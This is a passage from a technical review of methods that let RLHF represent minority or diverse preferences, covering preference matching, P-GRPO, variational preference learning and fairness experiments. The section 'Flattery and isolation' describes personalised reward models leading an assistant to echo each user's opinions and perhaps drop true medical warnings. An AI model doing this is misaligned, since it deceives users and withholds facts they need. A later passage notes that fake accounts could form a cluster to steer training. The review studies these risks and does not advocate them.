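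They also offer a proof that the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows, but this cannot be right as stated. If a group has supplied no comparisons, its weights w_u do not appear in the loss, so data from other groups cannot determine them. Sharing traits across groups reduces how much must be learned from a small group's own data, but some of that data is still needed. Sharing helps least when a minority cares about something that matters to nobody else, because the shared traits come mostly from the majority's comparisons and may not include it.

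### Matching the split in the feedback

Other methods leave the clusters alone and try to stop policy training from exaggerating the majority's lead. Preference matching, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)-\log \pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The average of the second term is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across responses. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives a policy proportional to e^{r(x,y)}. If annotators split seven to three between two responses, the policy gives those responses 70 and 30 per cent of the time, whatever probabilities the starting model assigned them.

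With real text, this formula gives too much probability to nonsense. A sensible reply that scores 10 points above a string of random words gets about 22,000 times its probability, but there are far more than 22,000 random strings for every sensible reply, so together the random strings are more likely. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only where the starting model's probability is at least a threshold α, and keep a KL-type penalty elsewhere.

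They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, with β = 1 and α = 0.3, the new method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, the best reduction was from 1.16 to 0.68.

A divergence of 1.57 is still large. A policy that always gave one of two replies would have that divergence if the reward model expected only 21 per cent of people to choose that reply. At 2.23, the figure would be 11 per cent. The improvement also had side effects:

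| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard training | Preference matching, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts its own text, and Xiao and colleagues treat the rise as a loss of quality that a developer must weigh against the better match. The fall in entropy is more surprising, since the method is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model's output on the responses above it. The replies also more than doubled in length, which users who like short answers would notice.

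Preference matching needs no information about users, but it keeps any distortion that pooling has introduced. If the method worked perfectly in the seven-to-three case, the majority would get the reply it likes less 30 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues propose a version with separate weights for variety and for closeness to the starting model, so a developer can adjust one without the other.

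The algorithm in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims at proportional shares more directly. It estimates how often each response beats each rival, takes every response's lowest win rate, and scales those figures so that they add up to one:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)},\qquad u(y)=\min_{z\ne y}P(y\succ z)$$

In the example with 80 secular and 20 religious users, the lowest win rates are 0.8 for the secular reply and 0.2 each for the religious and mixed replies. The policy therefore gives the secular reply 67 per cent of the time and the other two 17 per cent each. The minority's utility rises from 0 to 0.27, while the majority's falls from 1 to 0.77.

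A group's share cannot exceed its favourite's lowest win rate, so each favourite gets at least 1/Σu (here 83 per cent) of its group's share. The method needs only pooled comparisons and a way to sort replies into kinds. Its drawback is a lower ordinary win rate than DPO's in the test with ten colours.

### Giving different users different replies

A single policy has to divide its replies between clusters. If the assistant can tell what a user wants, it may not have to.

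Variational preference learning, a method from Poddar and colleagues, infers a user's preferences from their own choices. An encoder network reads some of the user's comparisons and estimates a short list of numbers that summarises their preferences, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The reward model uses those numbers to score responses, and the policy uses them to write responses. The method needs no demographic labels, but it needs several comparisons from every new user. Until it has them, the user gets something like a default reply.

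Apple's P-GRPO method instead groups users into clusters beforehand and compares each reward with past rewards from the same cluster. It requires a cluster label for everyone in the training data. Wang and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings from about 6,000 people. They formed ten clusters based on age, gender and occupation. Given a user's age, gender, occupation and recent films, a model had to pick which of four films the user watched next.

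The P-GRPO paper reports two different results for the same model, Qwen3-8B, and doesn't explain the difference. In the text, P-GRPO is right 65.77 per cent of the time and ordinary GRPO 63.79 per cent, a gain of about two percentage points. In a table comparing more methods, the figures are 75.66 and 71.90 per cent, a gain of nearly four points.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
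|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with rewards normalised within each cluster | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

For the film test, Wang and colleagues report this gap but not each cluster's accuracy or size, so readers can't tell whether small clusters gained. The fall from 12.5 to 11.3 points is also too small to be good evidence of greater fairness, because the gap differed by about 8 points between two setups they describe as equivalent to using no clusters. It was 10.1 points with a single cluster and 18.4 with completely random labels.

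The accuracy gain is better supported. It was statistically significant and persisted despite moderate labelling errors, with accuracy still at 75.2 per cent when a quarter of the cluster labels were replaced at random. The training barely changed Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test, which went from 71.29 to 71.25 per cent.

Variational preference learning was almost as accurate on average, but nearly doubled the gap. The worst cluster may have lost accuracy, since the gap grew by much more than the average rose. Inferring a user's type can therefore reproduce the original problem by giving the best results to people whose preferences are easiest to infer.

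Wang and colleagues report results by cluster for two writing tasks, in which an AI judge compared the texts. P-GRPO won more often than GRPO in every cluster. For book reviews, however, the clusters were star ratings, so all five-star reviews formed one cluster regardless of who wrote them. In the other task, describing the next song a listener would play, P-GRPO's overall win rate ranged from 50.1 to 56 per cent, depending on the judge and the wording of its instructions.

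### Flattery and isolation

A reward model fitted to one person learns to reward whatever that person likes, including agreement. Suppose half of all users like replies that support a tax rise and half like replies that oppose it. These preferences cancel out in a pooled reward model, but a personal reward model gives its user's preference full weight, so the assistant repeats each user's opinion back to them. Pooled training can also produce flattery, because users often reveal their views in the prompt, but personalisation adds a longer-lasting record of what each user likes to hear.

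Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that personalised models may isolate people by exposing them to fewer perspectives, and may contribute to polarisation. They also warn that someone could use the same tools to target misinformation at individuals. They recommend letting users see which group the system has put them in, change it, or opt out, and suggest that consistent behaviour may be better for factual information and safety-critical applications.

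That limit is sensible because an assistant that learns to leave out true medical warnings for users who doubt them could harm those users. A developer could test for this by giving a personalised model the same factual questions from users with opposite views and checking that the answers agree in substance.

### The procedural-fairness experiment

In the 2026 simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, separate reward models predicted the worst-served group's choices much better than one pooled model did. But the pooled model was a very weak baseline. It was right on only 46.9 per cent of choices between two responses, where guessing would be right on half. The shortfall could be sampling error, but a reward model that does no better than guessing has learned nothing useful about the raters as a whole.

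A good pooled model should have done much better. When three groups choose between two responses, at least two groups must lean the same way. If members of the groups pick their own group's kind of response 85, 85 and 80 per cent of the time, a reward model that always sided with the larger side would average at least 60 per cent:

$$\frac{0.85+0.80+0.15}{3}=0.60$$

If the groups were equally represented in the test, the separate models averaged between 67 and 70 per cent, at least 20 points above the pooled model. The pooled model may have failed to learn, because there were fewer than a thousand comparisons in total. If it had reached 60 per cent, the separate models' advantage would have been at most 10 points.

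The experiment also cannot show what happens to a minority, because all three groups were the same size. Groups of 48, 6 and 6 would have tested whether a small cluster has enough data to train its own reward model, which was a difficulty for MaxMin-RLHF. The researchers did not go on to train a policy, so they did not test whether any group would get better replies.

### Is there a trilemma?

In a 2025 position paper, Sahoo and colleagues argue that no RLHF system can at the same time represent diverse values closely, remain computationally tractable, and be robust to attacks and changing conditions. Their main argument is that the number of situations in which people's values might differ grows exponentially with the number of features needed to describe a situation.

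Twenty yes-or-no features, for example, produce about a million combinations. Collecting a thousand comparisons for each would take about a billion, over four thousand times as many as Community Alignment contains. If preferences could differ arbitrarily from one combination to the next, every combination would need its own data.

But preferences usually have some structure. If each feature shifts what people want by a fixed amount, a developer needs about twenty weights instead of a million. SharedRep-RLHF relies on a similar assumption when it reduces preferences to a few traits. Such assumptions can fail, most likely for people with unusual combinations of needs. That would leave some users badly served, but it wouldn't make the whole task intractable. A developer also doesn't have to represent every possible combination. A method that protects five named clusters needs about five reward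 models, and an assistant can ask a user which kind of reply they want.

The conflict between representation and robustness is more convincing. A rule that gives small groups more influence also gives more influence to a small group of attackers. Under maximin, a few fake accounts could redirect the policy by forming their own cluster and rejecting every reply except an advertisement, but they would have little effect under pooled training. Developers can reduce this risk by checking who belongs to each cluster, but doing so requires collecting more identity data. This trade-off is far from an impossibility, because developers can manage it to some extent.

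### Evidence from real users and use by developers

Most of the evidence comes from artificial preferences or records of behaviour, and computers judged nearly all the results.

| Work | Whose preferences? | Who or what judged the result? |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | GPT-4 following instructions, and rules for film reviews | GPT-4, and automatic scores for film reviews |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Formulas for sentiment, length, correctness and style | The same formulas |
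| Preference matching | Human annotators, not divided into groups | A reward model |
| P-GRPO | Real viewing and listening records, real book reviews, and reviews written by an AI model | The records, text similarity and AI judges |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Simulated raters | Choices by other simulated raters |

In these tests, no members of an outvoted group talked to an assistant before and after the change and said which version served them better. P-GRPO has the most data from real people, but predicting the next film somebody watched is very different from giving that person good advice. Newer work on personalisation may be closer to real use. Wang and colleagues cite FSPO, a 2025 method that learns to adapt to a user from a few examples. According to its title, training on synthetic preferences leads to "effective personalization to real users". That would be evidence about personalisation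 in general, but a high average win rate among real users could still hide a cluster of users whom the method serves badly.

Researchers at Apple developed P-GRPO and tested it on research datasets, but they do not mention using it in a product. The large developers' public training summaries do not show whether any commercial assistant already uses cluster-specific reward models, a maximin rule or any of the other methods.
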